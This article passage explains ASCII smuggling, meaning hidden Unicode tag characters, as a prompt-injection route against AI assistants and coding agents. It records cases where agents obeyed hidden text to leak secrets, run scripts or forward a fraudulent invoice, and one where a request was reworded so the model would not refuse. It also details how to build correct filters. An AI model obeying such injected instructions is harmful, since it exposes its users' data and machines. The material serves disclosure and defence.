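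The instructions could be in ordinary letters, though an attacker could hide them too. The instructions included a sample of text in tag characters to help Copilot encode text correctly. The invisible characters mattered in step 4 because a link that visibly ended in a login code might have made the victim suspicious.

The attack depended on Copilot's ability to search the mailbox without asking the user and to display clickable links to any website. The automatic search meant that anyone who could send the victim one email could reach the victim's other emails. The attacker needed the victim to click a link because Microsoft had already blocked an easier method, in which its chatbot leaked the data by loading an image from the attacker's server, without any action by the user.

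Rehberger first reported the invisible characters on January 17, 2024. Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity, which was understandable because invisible output does little harm by itself. Rehberger replied that it would be more serious as part of a longer attack, and on February 10 he sent Microsoft a complete attack that extracted sales figures. Microsoft opened an internal case three days later. By July the attack no longer worked, apparently because Copilot had stopped displaying the links. Microsoft did not answer Rehberger's question about what it had changed. Copilot was still vulnerable to injected instructions.

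### Coding agents

Many coding agents can run commands on the user's computer, which makes them riskier than a mail assistant in that respect. In the summer of 2025, Rehberger showed that several would run commands written in tag characters.

Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes an attack on Amp, an agent made by Sourcegraph. Hidden text made Amp search for an environment variable, a setting where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. Amp then put the value into a web address and opened it, which sent the secret to the attacker. This time the user didn't have to click anything, because Amp could fetch web pages on its own. Models often refuse to put an access key in a link, so Rehberger described the search more vaguely. The attack was also more reliable when a short visible phrase came before the hidden text. Rehberger reported the problem on June 14, 2025, and Sourcegraph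 quickly fixed it, apparently by cleaning the input before the model read it.

Amazon Q, an extension for Visual Studio Code with over a million downloads, had the same weakness. The attacker's hidden instructions were in a file that the user asked the agent to explain. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, they could let the attacker run any program on the user's machine. This was possible because the agent had access to `find`, a command that searches for files but can also start other programs. The Claude model behind Amazon Q sometimes refused the hidden instructions.

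Rehberger reported the flaw to Amazon on July 5, after having trouble finding out where to report it. Amazon said on August 8 that it had resolved the flaw, but it issued no public advisory or CVE number, so users with an old version had no official notice that it was unsafe.

Google's agent Jules works on issues, which are bug reports and requests that outsiders can usually post on a public project. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes an issue with a visible request for a harmless code comment and hidden instructions to add an extra function, then compile and run the program. Jules wrote a plan, approved it automatically and carried out the hidden instructions.

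The hidden request appeared in ordinary letters in the plan, so a user who had to approve the plan could have noticed it there, but not by reading the original issue. An approval screen is therefore more useful when it shows what the model intends to do than when it repeats the text the model received, as in Rashidi's experiment with tool descriptions. Rehberger reported the Jules problem on May 26, 2025, and could still reproduce it on August 15, after Google had made the product generally available.

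### Rule files and skills

A rule file contains a project's standing instructions for coding assistants, so an assistant has less reason to distrust it than an issue written by a stranger. When GitHub introduced its banner for hidden text on May 1, 2025, it referred users to Pillar Security's work on a "Rules File Backdoor". An attacker who gets an apparently harmless rule file into a project can use hidden instructions to make the assistant write malicious code for everyone working on the project. The code does damage when a programmer accepts and runs it.

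GitHub's banner can alert someone who reads the file on its website. It does not remove the characters, so an assistant that loads the file still receives them.

Invisible text can also be hidden in skills, which are folders of instructions that teach an agent a particular task and that people share online. In February 2026, Rehberger took a skill called "security-best-practices" from OpenAI's curated collection and added an invisible line telling the agent to download a script and run it. Claude Code did so when a user invoked the skill. The user had turned on automatic approval for shell commands; otherwise, the agent would normally have asked first. Embrace The Red reports that the attack also worked in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model.

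Rehberger then scanned OpenAI's collection and the public one for OpenClaw, another agent. Both contained invisible characters, mostly in emoji and in a few test files for security scanners, but nothing that looked like hidden instructions. Researchers had already found plenty of malicious skills. Perhaps the attackers didn't need to hide anything, because many users install a skill without reading it.

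### False facts in a calendar

Hidden text can do harm without giving the model an order. In *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, FireTail researcher Viktor Markopoulos, writing as vict0ni, describes sending a calendar invitation with the visible title "Meeting." Gemini, which had access to the calendar, read the title to the user as "Meeting. It is optional." Other hidden text replaced the description, the link and the organiser, who in one case became Barack Obama.

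The victim did not have to accept the invitation. Gemini had automatic access to anything a stranger put in the calendar, which let it read the event as soon as it appeared.

The Obama test included an instruction telling Gemini not to mention the real sender. But "It is optional" is a false statement about a meeting, not an instruction. A model that never obeyed instructions in outside text could still repeat it, so training models to resist prompt injection doesn't solve this problem.

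### Millions of emails with no hidden instructions

Microsoft's mail-security researchers built a search for tag characters in email, hoping to find hidden instructions to AI assistants. It matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes what the researchers found in a sample.

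The emails advertised business loans and credit lines, and contained no instructions to any AI system. The senders had put a single tag character, the invisible copy of a space, inside words that a spam filter might look for:

```
stored:     fun[U+E0020]ding
displayed:  funding
```

The recipient sees a normal word, while a filter that searches for the exact string "funding" finds nothing. A machine-learning filter may also do worse, because its tokenizer can split the word into "fun", some rare tokens and "ding". Phishing emails found by Avanan show that attackers had used zero-width characters in this way since at least 2018. Microsoft links the new choice of character to the publicity that AI security researchers had given the Tags block. That is plausible, but the emails don't show how the senders came across it.

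In its first weeks, the campaign sent between 1 million and 2.37 million matching messages each weekday, peaking on February 26, and almost none on weekends. By late March the weekday volume had fallen by about 80%, and the heavy use of tag characters ended after May 15. The same senders had been active without the characters before February and continued without them afterwards.

Most of the messages came from domains whose names combined a small set of words, such as "capital", "boost" and "funding". Microsoft counted 148 of these domains on the first day. The senders used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, so the mail came from servers with a good reputation and its links went through the service's own tracking pages.

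None of this seems to have helped much against Microsoft. Protections that did not depend on the tag characters, such as checks on the reputation of senders and links, caught over 99% of the messages. If the same share applied on the busiest day, those protections missed at most about 24,000 messages. Microsoft can also make an image of a message and read the visible words from it, which defeats the trick. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its own checks reached the same verdict with or without the invisible characters.

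Both companies were describing their own defences, and other mail systems may have done worse. IRONSCALES, which sells a competing product, reported that a similar email, which split "credit" and "rates", got past content filters. The email also passed the three standard tests of a sender's identity, SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Those tests only help to confirm that a message comes from the domain it names, so a fraudster who owns a domain can pass them.

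The characters may have made the campaign easier to find. They almost never occur in normal email except in a few flag emoji, so Microsoft could use them to identify the messages and trace the domains behind those messages.

### An invoice with orders for an agent

Criminals had already put instructions for language models in emails, but usually to fool a security filter. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 that contained a passage telling the model to classify the message as benign. The passage was in ordinary letters, hidden by the email's formatting. Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026) that attempts to influence such verdicts made up almost all the prompt injection their company, Sublime Security, was seeing in real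 attacks.

On October 22, 2026, Sublime Security observed a different attack, which *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) summarises. The emails were a conventional invoice fraud aimed at financial controllers, the people who oversee a company's accounts. They asked for about $88,000 on behalf of a cybersecurity firm, appeared to come from the target company's chief executive or co-founder, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Fabricated earlier messages made the request look like part of an ongoing conversation.

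Each email also contained an instruction, written in tag characters, for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its PDF to another address at the same company, apparently in accounts payable. The attackers formed the address with "plus addressing", a feature of many mail systems that ignores any text between a plus sign and the @.

Forwarding a fraudulent invoice inside the company could put it in front of someone whose job is to pay invoices. Because the message would come from the controller's mailbox, it might look as if the controller had approved the invoice. This only works if the agent is allowed to send email without asking.

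The attackers wrote the instruction in tag characters and also formatted it as tiny white text, possibly in case a mail program ignored the formatting or drew boxes for characters it couldn't display. The tag characters also hid the instruction from any filter that searched for suspicious English phrases without decoding the characters first.

Sublime Security tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and advised the user to report it. Trent does not report that any agent forwarded the message or that any company paid.

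The campaign therefore shows that criminals are trying this, but not that it works. They have little reason to stop, because the hidden line takes almost no effort to add and the visible fraud can succeed without it. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the company's October 26 report on the campaign under "attack spotlight", next to an October 14 report on attacks using tag characters. Other companies were finding instructions to AI systems in email at about the same time. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that Barracuda found phishing messages aimed at both people and their AI assistants, though not necessarily with invisible characters.

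### Is it just social engineering?

FireTail reported its Gemini results to Google on September 18, 2025. Google took no action, according to Cyber Security News, and FireTail published the results. Google explained that this was social engineering, not a security bug, according to Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025). Social engineering means tricking a person into doing something harmful, and on that view users are responsible for not being tricked.

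Some news coverage confused ASCII smuggling with ordinary text hidden by formatting. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* illustrates the attack with white text in a font of size zero. Removing tag characters would leave that text in place.

Google's argument has some force, because several of FireTail's attacks work only if someone believes the false organiser or visits the malicious link. But people can usually protect themselves from social engineering by looking carefully at the message, and here the calendar shows them nothing suspicious. The false information comes from Gemini, which they have good reason to trust about their own calendar. The argument fits Jules even less well, since the agent added and ran the code without the attacker having to persuade anyone.

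It is also hard to reconcile with Google's earlier position. In February 2024, Rehberger reported that tag characters influenced Gemini models, and Google accepted this as a valid bug. Gemini models at the time were less capable of following such instructions, but they often followed them after the release of Gemini 2.5 in 2025, which made the old report more important.

### Whose job is the filter?

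Anthropic, by contrast, did not intend to stop its models from interpreting tag characters, as far as Rehberger knew in 2025. That left the job to developers who build applications on the models. A reasonable argument for this is that developers know what their applications need. A tool for investigating suspicious emails, for example, might need the model to see the hidden text. Sourcegraph's quick repair also suggests that the fix is not difficult.

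Developers have to know about the problem before they can remove these characters themselves. Amp, Amazon Q and Jules all turned out to have the same weakness within a few months, more than a year after Rehberger had reported it to the major model makers. At that point, to Rehberger's knowledge, only OpenAI removed the characters before they reached its models, which protected applications whose developers had never heard of the Tags block. A company that makes its own application, as Google does with Jules and Anthropic with claude.ai, can't leave this work to other developers.

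FireTail's tests made Anthropic's products look safer than Rehberger's did. BeyondMachines' *Cybersecurity experts warn of ASCII Smuggling prompt injection vulnerability* lists Claude with ChatGPT and Copilot among the systems that remove tag characters. This is doubtful for Claude, because Rehberger got agents based on it to follow text written in these characters both before and after FireTail's tests. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 also summarised a hidden message for the user, so the message must have reached the model. Claude Code began to detect and refuse such text in February 2026, while claude.ai still did not, but Rehberger could not tell whether Anthropic had added that protection on purpose.

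Google has since described its defences in more detail in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). Gavish writes that the company reproduces publicly disclosed attacks, trains Gemini to ignore instructions in outside data, and can quickly deploy "point fixes" that match patterns in text. Filtering tag characters would be an easy point fix, but Gavish doesn't mention these characters. In an August 2026 test, two Gemini models still obeyed instructions written in pasted tag characters. The test did not cover Gmail or Calendar, where Google may have added a filter without announcing it.

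The table compares the companies' earlier responses with the latest evidence. The August 2026 results come from the tests with hidden text in student assignments.

| Company | In 2024 and 2025 | Most recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed tag characters before they reached its models | August 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol did not react to them |
| Anthropic | Left filtering to application developers | August 2026: Claude Opus 5 warned the user and did not obey |
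| Google | Accepted a bug report in 2024, took no action on FireTail's in 2025 | August 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash obeyed |
| xAI | FireTail found Grok vulnerable | August 2026: Grok 4.5 obeyed |
| Microsoft | Blocked the Copilot attack by July 2024 | September 2026: advised removing tag characters from email before an assistant reads it |
| Sourcegraph | Cleaned Amp's input | No later test |
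| Amazon | Declared the Amazon Q flaw resolved in August 2025 | No later test |

A product that handles tag characters safely may still accept other invisible text. In January 2026, FireTail hid a command in the variation selectors after a moon emoji. Gemini detected the unusual characters but couldn't decode them until the visible part of the prompt explained how. It then carried out the command. Someone who later checks the conversation log may see only the explanation and the emoji.

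## How is a filter for invisible characters built correctly?

A filter that deletes tag characters can fit on one line. Cisco prints such a line in Python, which keeps every character outside the range U+E0000 to U+E007F. But it also turns the flag of England into a plain black flag and ignores the other families of invisible characters. And it protects the model only if no later step puts tag characters back. Several published filters go wrong over the order of their steps. A safe order is:

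1. Finish all decoding and text extraction, and join the pieces of the prompt.
2. Read the result as whole code points.
3. Recognise the invisible sequences that the application allows, such as the three flags.
4. Remove or flag every other invisible character.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.
6. Run the content checks, such as a search for forbidden phrases.
7. Send the model exactly the string that passed the checks.

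### Decoding comes first

A filter that searches a raw file can miss a tag character written as visible ASCII text. In JSON, a format that programs commonly use to exchange data with a model, a sender can write the tag letter A as `\udb40\udc41`. In a web page, the same letter can be written as `&#xE0041;`. The filter finds nothing to remove in either case, because the invisible character appears only when a later program decodes the text. Email attachments and PDF files cause the same problem, since a filter can find the characters only after the text is extracted.

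The filter should run after the last decoding step, but it shouldn't decode anything the application wouldn't. For example, a programmer might ask a model what `\udb40\udc41` means, and a filter that decoded the escape sequence would delete it from the question.

The joined prompt needs its own filtering pass because characters can change where two pieces meet. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) warns that joining two normalized strings may produce a string that is not normalized. If one string ends in "a" and the next begins with a combining circumflex, the correct result is the single character "â". Likewise, one piece of a prompt can end with half of a tag character and the next can begin with the other half. Filtering each source as it arrives is still useful because it shows where the characters came from.

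### Half characters

UTF-16, the encoding that Java and JavaScript use for strings, stores text in units of 16 bits. A unit has 65,536 possible values, so a code point above U+FFFF takes two units, called a surrogate pair. The high surrogate comes from the range D800 to DBFF and the low surrogate from DC00 to DFFF. To encode the tag letter A, U+E0041, software subtracts hexadecimal 10000, which leaves D0041. It splits the 20 bits of that number into two halves, hexadecimal 340 and 41, then adds D800 to the first and DC00 to the second, which gives DB40 DC41.

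A filter that looks at one unit at a time will never find a tag character, because no unit is as large as E0000. Even a filter that combines the pairs correctly can fail, as AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* shows. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business, and its example is a Java function that developers often recommend online. Suppose an attacker sends it the four units DB40 DB40 DC41 DC41. The brackets mark what Java reads as a tag character:

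```
received:          DB40 [DB40 DC41] DC41
after one pass:    [DB40 DC41]
after two passes:  (nothing)
```

Only the two units in the middle form a valid pair. The function deletes that pair and keeps the lone surrogates on either side, because neither is in the tag range. They now stand next to each other, so the function has created a new tag letter A. (AWS uses the old language tag, U+E0001, in its version of the example.)

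AWS's corrected function repeats the pass until the text stops changing, and it also deletes lone surrogates. Deleting them is enough on its own in this example, because a single pass removes the first lone surrogate, the tag letter and the second lone surrogate.

Repetition alone would also work, but an attacker could make it very slow. A text with 100,000 high surrogates followed by 100,000 low ones would need 100,000 passes, because each pass removes only the pair in the middle.

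Developers can also replace a lone surrogate with U+FFFD, the replacement character, which many fonts draw as a question mark in a diamond. According to the Unicode Consortium, conversion software usually either reports an error or inserts this character when it can't convert data. The replacement leaves a visible trace and keeps the code units on either side from joining.

Developers shouldn't copy AWS's code without testing it. The corrected Java function shortens each code point to its last four hexadecimal digits before checking whether it is a surrogate. U+1D800 becomes D800, so the function deletes a valid symbol from SignWriting, a script for sign languages. It also deletes 2,048 rare Chinese ideographs, from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF. Checking whether the full code point falls between D800 and DFFF avoids this. AWS's Python version makes that check, but it won't run as printed because it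 marks a comment with `//`, which means division in Python.

The function that AWS criticises also has a simpler fault. It uses "less than or equal to" where it needs "less than", and makes the matching error at the other end of the range, so it lets through both U+E0000 and U+E007F.

### Three flags and no others

The filter has to identify permitted sequences before it removes anything, or it will strip the tag characters from the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. When Microsoft searched email for hidden instructions, the first version of its search flagged every character in the Tags block, so it repeatedly flagged legitimate messages that contained one of these flags.

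The exemption is easy to make too wide. Cisco explains the format with an imaginary region called "ABC", whose flag would be a black flag, the tags for A, B and C, and the closing character U+E007F. A developer could conclude from this that any tags between a black flag and U+E007F are legitimate. An attacker could then write:

```
stored:     [black flag][a whole instruction in tag characters][U+E007F]
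displayed:  a black flag
```

A filter should accept only three complete sequences, each made up of the black flag, tags spelling "gbeng", "gbsct" or "gbwls", and a final U+E007F. It should remove any tag that directly follows the U+E007F, because that tag is outside the sequence. Limiting the number of tags per flag isn't enough, because a row of black flags could carry the instruction a few letters at a time.

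### Which characters to remove

Hand-written lists of characters to remove tend to have gaps. *enclawed* (2026), a framework for securing personal AI assistants, includes a function that cleans incoming messages, retrieved documents and tool results. The function removes nine bidirectional controls and five zero-width characters, but not tag characters, variation selectors or right-to-left marks, so an instruction written in tag characters would pass through it.

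The Unicode Consortium's Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property is a better starting point. It covers all variation selectors, almost all format characters, and a few unusual cases such as the fillers used in Korean text. The format characters it covers include the soft hyphen, U+00AD, which marks where a word may break at the end of a line and is invisible unless the word breaks there. The soft hyphen isn't in any of the four families that cause most of the trouble, but according to Microsoft, spammers have long used it to split words.

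The property also covers the whole range from U+E0000 to U+E0FFF, including unassigned code points. The Consortium has reserved these for future format characters and tells software to draw nothing for them. An attacker can therefore use them for a private code, and a filter that checks only for assigned characters would miss them.

*Unicode Character Database* (Whistler, 2026), the guide to the Consortium's data files, advises developers to use such properties directly rather than reconstruct them from other lists, which can introduce errors. The data can change between Unicode versions, so a filter needs occasional updates.

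A filter needs a separate rule for surrogates, private-use characters and control characters such as the backspace, because the property leaves them out. The Consortium wants software to show these characters as a visible symbol when it can't interpret them. The property also includes characters that people need, such as the joiners in Persian and Hindi, so a filter that deletes everything the property covers will damage ordinary text.

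### Why one pass may not be enough

A rule that depends on a character's neighbours can give a different answer after a deletion. Suppose a filter deletes all tag characters, and also deletes any variation selector that directly follows another selector. The second rule is meant to stop hidden data of the kind GlassWorm used. An attacker puts a tag character between the selectors:

```
received:          selector, tag, selector, tag, selector
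after one pass:    selector, selector, selector
after two passes:  selector
```

On the first pass, no selector follows another selector, so the filter removes only the tags. The hidden data is still intact, but its selectors are now next to each other, so the second pass catches them.

A loop that only deletes characters must eventually stop, because each pass shortens the text. If the filter also inserts characters, its developer has to check that one step doesn't keep undoing another.

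### Check after removing, and send what was checked

The split word "fun[U+E0020]ding" from the phishing emails shows what happens when a prompt pipeline puts the steps in the wrong order:

| Order | Text that the check searches | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then remove | fun[U+E0020]ding | funding |
| Remove from a copy, check the copy, send the original | funding | fun[U+E0020]ding |
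| Remove, check, send the same string | funding | funding |

In the first case, the search for "funding" finds nothing, and the filter then puts the forbidden word back together and passes it to the model. In the second, the check catches this word but would miss an instruction written entirely in tag characters, because the copy would contain only the harmless visible text while the model would also receive the instruction. Microsoft's rule for email is to "normalize before you match", and the company recommends also normalizing text before an AI assistant takes it in.

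Replacing the tag character with a visible symbol would also make the search fail, because "fun�ding" still doesn't match "funding". An application can use a log or a warning to show where the characters were, and run the check on the text with them deleted.

The cleaning function in *enclawed* shows how a gap in one step can make a later step fail. The function removes some invisible characters, then looks for lines that start with words such as "system:", which an attacker might use to imitate the operator's instructions, and labels those lines as user content. It doesn't remove tag characters, so it wouldn't label a line that starts with "sys[U+E0020]tem:".

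The function's last step adds a zero-width character before any three backticks, which would otherwise end a code block, so that outside text can't close the code block that contains it. This protection disappears if another filter later removes zero-width characters, so a visible character would be safer. According to its description, the function first replaces every ASCII control character except the tab. If the code does this, it also replaces the line breaks, and later steps that look for the start of a line will find only one line.

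An application must not trim, decode, translate or normalize text after checking it, because the string it sends could then differ from the one it checked. Developers can confirm that the two strings match by comparing their hashes, for example with SHA-256.

### Why standard normalization doesn't help

Normalization does not remove invisible tag characters, though developers may expect it to. NFKC, the most thorough of the standard forms, uses a table to replace many special characters with plainer ones, such as the single character "ﬁ" with the two letters "fi", or a superscript 5 with an ordinary 5. Tag characters have no entry in the table, so NFKC leaves them unchanged.

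A variant named NFKC_Casefold does remove them. According to the Unicode Consortium, it applies the NFKC replacements, removes differences between capital and small letters, and deletes every character with the Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property.

*U+E004E Tag Latin Capital Letter N Unicode Character*, a web page that reproduces Unicode's data for one tag character, confirms both points. The value of "NFKC Quick Check" is "Yes", which means that the character can appear in NFKC text. "Changes When NFKC Casefolded" is also "Yes". The two operations have these effects:

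| Text | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold |
|---|---|---|
| fun[U+E0020]ding | No change | funding |
| ﬁ (one character) | fi | fi |
| Heiß | No change | heiss |
| Flag of England | No change | Black flag |

The Consortium designed NFKC_Casefold for comparing identifiers, such as variable names, and it is too destructive for a prompt. It changes "US" to "us" and removes the joiners from Persian words and emoji. Even plain NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", according to the Consortium, because it can erase differences in meaning. In mathematics, for example, it changes "i⁹" to "i9".

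NFKC_Casefold can still help with the content check. After cleaning the text properly, an application can make a casefolded copy and search both versions for forbidden phrases. A match in either version should raise an alarm. The casefolded copy must not replace the cleaned text in the prompt.

### Where the filter can sit

A filter can run in any of the programs that text passes through on its way to a model. Graves considers the tokenizer the most robust place, because the model then never receives the hidden content. The tokenizer is the last program to handle the text, so no later step can restore the characters. People who download a model to run it themselves also get the filter, provided they use the original tokenizer.

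The tokenizer has to delete whole invisible characters before it divides text into bytes. After that, the token for the byte F3 could belong to a tag character, a variation selector or a private-use character, so a filter that deletes it would damage all three kinds.

A filter in the tokenizer protects the model, but not a keyword search, an approval screen or a log that handles the text earlier. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses between the stages of AI systems, states, "If safety controls begin after tokenization, they begin too late." It appears to disagree with Graves because the two are concerned with protecting different parts of the system.

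Some systems use a separate model to check prompts for safety, and its tokenizer may treat invisible characters differently from the main model's. The safety model could then approve a text without receiving hidden instructions that the main model follows. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends testing that both tokenizers handle zero-width characters, bidirectional controls and look-alike letters the same way.

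A filter in the model provider's API, like the one OpenAI appeared to have in 2025, covers every application that uses the API. But if the provider silently deletes invisible characters, it can undo an application's checks. An application searching for "funding" would miss "fun[U+E0020]ding" and send it on, and the provider would then turn it into "funding". An application that checks content therefore still needs its own filter. It could rely on the provider more safely if the provider rejected text containing invisible characters or reported what it had removed.

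A company can route the requests from all its applications through one server, called a gateway, so that its security team has only one filter to maintain. AWS suggests running the filter code in Lambda, its service for small programs that start automatically when data arrives. The gateway has to unpack each request before filtering it, and the request may not show which passages came from a user and which from a web page. The gateway also can't protect an application that connects to the model directly.

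Customers of Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models, can instead set up "denied topics" that detect or block prompts and replies containing tag characters. Denied topics don't remove the characters from the text, so one false positive can stop a whole message. AWS's suggested settings include two tag letters from the start of the flag sequences as an example of what to block, and AWS advises customers to test for false positives. Five examples in the settings are meant to be tag characters written as surrogate pairs but are variation selectors. DB40 DD41, for instance, is U+E0141, not the tag letter A.

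The application has the most information, including where each passage came from and which languages its users write. It can also show the user the same cleaned text that it sends to the model, which matters when the user has to approve an action. But every developer has to build the filter and apply it to every path into the model.

### Inputs that developers forget

A filter on the chat box alone would miss most attacks on agents, because the text comes from somewhere else. Retrieved web pages, emails and documents need filtering, including their titles and file names. FireTail got false facts to Gemini through the details of a calendar event. Tool results also need filtering, as do tool descriptions, which an agent may load before the user has typed anything.

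Skill files and rule files are easy to overlook because they look like part of the program. An application should filter a skill file each time it loads the file, because filtering only at installation will miss invisible characters added in a later update.

The same applies to memory, the notes that some agents save and add to later prompts. Notes saved before the developer installed the filter may still contain invisible characters, and so may old entries in a search index. To catch these, the filter has to run when text is read from storage, not only when it is saved.

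A hidden message can also get past the filter when an agent can run code. If the original file is still on the computer, the agent can decode the message there, and the output is visible text, which a filter for invisible characters won't remove. Graves suggests flagging programs that use typical decoding commands, such as Python's `ord()`, which gives a character's code point. But legitimate programs also use `ord()`, so the flag is more useful as an extra warning when the file is already known to contain hidden characters. Storing only a cleaned copy of the file where the agent works would prevent this decoding.

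### What the model writes

The model's output needs the same filter, as the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot showed. The filter should run before the application displays the answer, saves it to memory, passes it to another model or uses it in a command. If the application streams the answer, the filter has to hold back an incomplete character or flag sequence until the rest arrives.

For code and database queries, *Unvalidated Trust* recommends displaying invisible characters as escape sequences and asking for confirmation before the system releases the text. Silently deleting these characters is riskier in code than in prose, because a string in a program may legitimately contain one, and deleting it changes what the program does without warning the user.

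### Logs and alarms

A filter that deletes characters without logging them also destroys evidence of an attack. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends logging the removed or changed code points, comparing the original text with the cleaned version, and raising an alarm when the two differ. It recommends that the system wait for approval when such characters appear near code or a database query.

Invisible characters should appear in the log as written-out code points, as in "fun<U+E0020>ding", because the program that displays the log may hide the characters too. The log should also include each character's source and position. If someone later asks a model to analyse the log, written-out code points are safer than the original characters.

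The number of invisible characters that should trigger an alarm depends on the filter's purpose. Cisco's rule for YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns, fires only if it finds more than ten matches, on the reasoning that a real hidden instruction would be longer. It would miss an email with a single tag character in the word "funding", but it would fire on two England flag emoji, which together contain twelve tag characters.

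In email, even one tag character can justify an alarm. After Microsoft excluded the three flags from its search, the few remaining matches came mostly from mail-security systems, mailbox providers and researchers.

### A short acceptance test

These inputs cover the mistakes described above, for an application that allows the three flags:

| Input | Correct result |
|---|---|
| fun[U+E0020]ding | "funding", and the keyword check finds it |
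| DB40 DB40 DC41 DC41 | No tag character and no lone surrogate |
| DB40 at the end of one piece, DC41 at the start of the next | No tag character and no lone surrogate |
| `\udb40\udc41` as an escape in a JSON request | No tag character after decoding |
| Flags of England, Scotland and Wales | No change |
| Black flag, tags for "abc", U+E007F | Black flag only |
| Flag of England and one extra tag letter | Flag of England only |
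| U+E0000 or U+E007F alone | Nothing |
| Variation selectors with tag characters between them | No run of selectors |
| U+1D800 | No change |

Running the filter on its own output should change nothing. Developers should also send the first input through every path into the model, including a web page, a tool result, a skill file and a saved memory. They should also have the model write that input in a reply.

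Developers should test the filter by checking for invisible characters in the final request to the model, not by judging the model's response. A hidden instruction can pass through the filter without affecting the response, and the model's next version may follow it.

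## What does removal break, and what does it leave untouched?

That test protects only the invisible characters in three flags, so a filter could pass it and still misspell Persian. The damage depends on which family of characters the filter removes and where the text goes next. A model can often work out a damaged word from its context, but a reader sees the mistake, and a program that needs an exact copy may fail.

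### Words that need a joiner or non-joiner

The Persian word for "update", *be-ruz*, has a non-joiner between its two parts. Leroy and Davis point out that without it the letters spell the name Behrooz. The harm varies from word to word:

| Word | With the invisible character | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Persian *be-ruz* | "update" | The name Behrooz |
| Persian, six letters | "a letter" | "names" |
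| Persian *bahre-vari* | "efficiency" | Nonsense |
| Persian *mi-ravam* | "I'm going" | Same meaning, poor spelling |
| Malayalam word for "eyewitness" | Correct | Wrong letter forms |
| Sinhala name of Sri Lanka | Correct | "Sri" has an unacceptable shape |

The six-letter word and the Malayalam and Sinhala examples come from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), a standard for detecting deceptive text. In the Sinhala name, deleting the ordinary space between "Sri" and "Lanka" does less harm than deleting the invisible joiner inside "Sri".

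The words for "efficiency" and "I'm going" come from Sarabadani (2016), a native speaker who commented on the non-joiner for a web standards group. Old keyboards lacked the character, so people typed a full space instead. Persian text on the web contains many of these misspellings, and a model trained on it can probably cope with them in its input. Removing non-joiners from the model's answers does more damage. It puts a spelling mistake in almost every present-tense verb, because these verbs start with *mi-*.

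Deleting zero-width spaces from Thai or Khmer doesn't change any letters, but lines may then break in the middle of a word.

### Emoji and flags

UnicodeFYI's *Default Ignorable* breaks a family emoji into a man, a joiner, a woman, a joiner and a girl. Without the joiners, the reader sees three separate people. The rainbow flag consists of a white flag, U+FE0F, a joiner and a rainbow, although *quirks and limitations of emoji flags* (2019) omits the joiner from its list of parts. Deleting the invisible characters leaves a rainbow next to a white flag, which on its own can mean surrender.

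The three flags made with tag characters lose more, because they all turn into the same black flag. Take a football result:

```
stored:          [flag of England] 2–1 [flag of Wales]
after deletion:  [black flag] 2–1 [black flag]
```

This message doesn't contain enough information for a model to summarise who won. Northern Ireland has no fourth flag emoji to protect, because it has no official flag and, as Emojipedia explains, the 2016 proposal left it out. A writer can also build a flag of Texas from a black flag and the tags for "ustx", but most systems don't draw it. A filter that keeps only the three flags therefore removes very little that readers would see.

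Removing variation selectors does less damage. According to a Unicode Consortium proposal on source code, most of the 256 have no visible effect in almost all contexts. Without its selector, a red heart may turn into a plain black one. Leroy and Davis give the example of ⋚, a mathematical symbol whose equals sign slants when a selector follows the symbol. The loss is more serious for an ideograph in a surname, because a family may insist on one particular form.

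### Direction controls

Deleting direction controls costs a model almost nothing, since the words reach it in stored order either way. The cost falls on people who read the text afterwards. Leroy and Davis give an Arabic sentence that means "YouTube is a subsidiary of Google" and has a control at each end. Here capitals stand for the Arabic words:

```
stored:          [U+202B]YouTube SUBSIDIARY OF Google[U+202C]
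displayed:       Google FO YRAIDISBUS YouTube
after deletion:  YouTube FO YRAIDISBUS Google
```

Arabic readers start at the right, so after the deletion the sentence appears to mean that Google is a subsidiary of YouTube. Software that guesses a paragraph's direction from its first letter would not fix this, because that letter is the Latin Y in YouTube.

This complicates the advice to show users the same cleaned text that the model receives, because cleaning can make an accurate sentence misleading. Deleting override characters can instead correct a misleading display. For example, the reversed account number from *Bad Characters* would appear as 4321, the number the computer would actually pay.

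### Files and suspicious messages

Many coding agents edit a file by quoting the passage they want to replace, and the editing tool looks for an exact match. If a filter deleted a zero-width non-joiner before the model read the passage, the quotation won't match and the edit will fail. An agent that rewrites the whole file will instead save it without the character and report no error.

Some files exist to hold invisible characters, such as the scanner test files that Embrace The Red found among the agent skills. If an agent rewrote such a file from filtered text, the scanner would have nothing to detect. Leroy and Davis recommend that programming languages not silently normalize string contents, and the same reasoning applies to agents that edit programs.

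An editing tool can avoid both problems by showing the model each invisible character as an escape sequence and converting it back when saving the file. The notation must not already occur in the file, or the tool will also convert escape sequences that the programmer typed.

Security analysts also need the hidden characters to find out what a suspicious message contains. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 was able to warn a user about hidden instructions only because nobody had removed them. A filter that shows the user what it deleted can provide the same warning without relying on the model.

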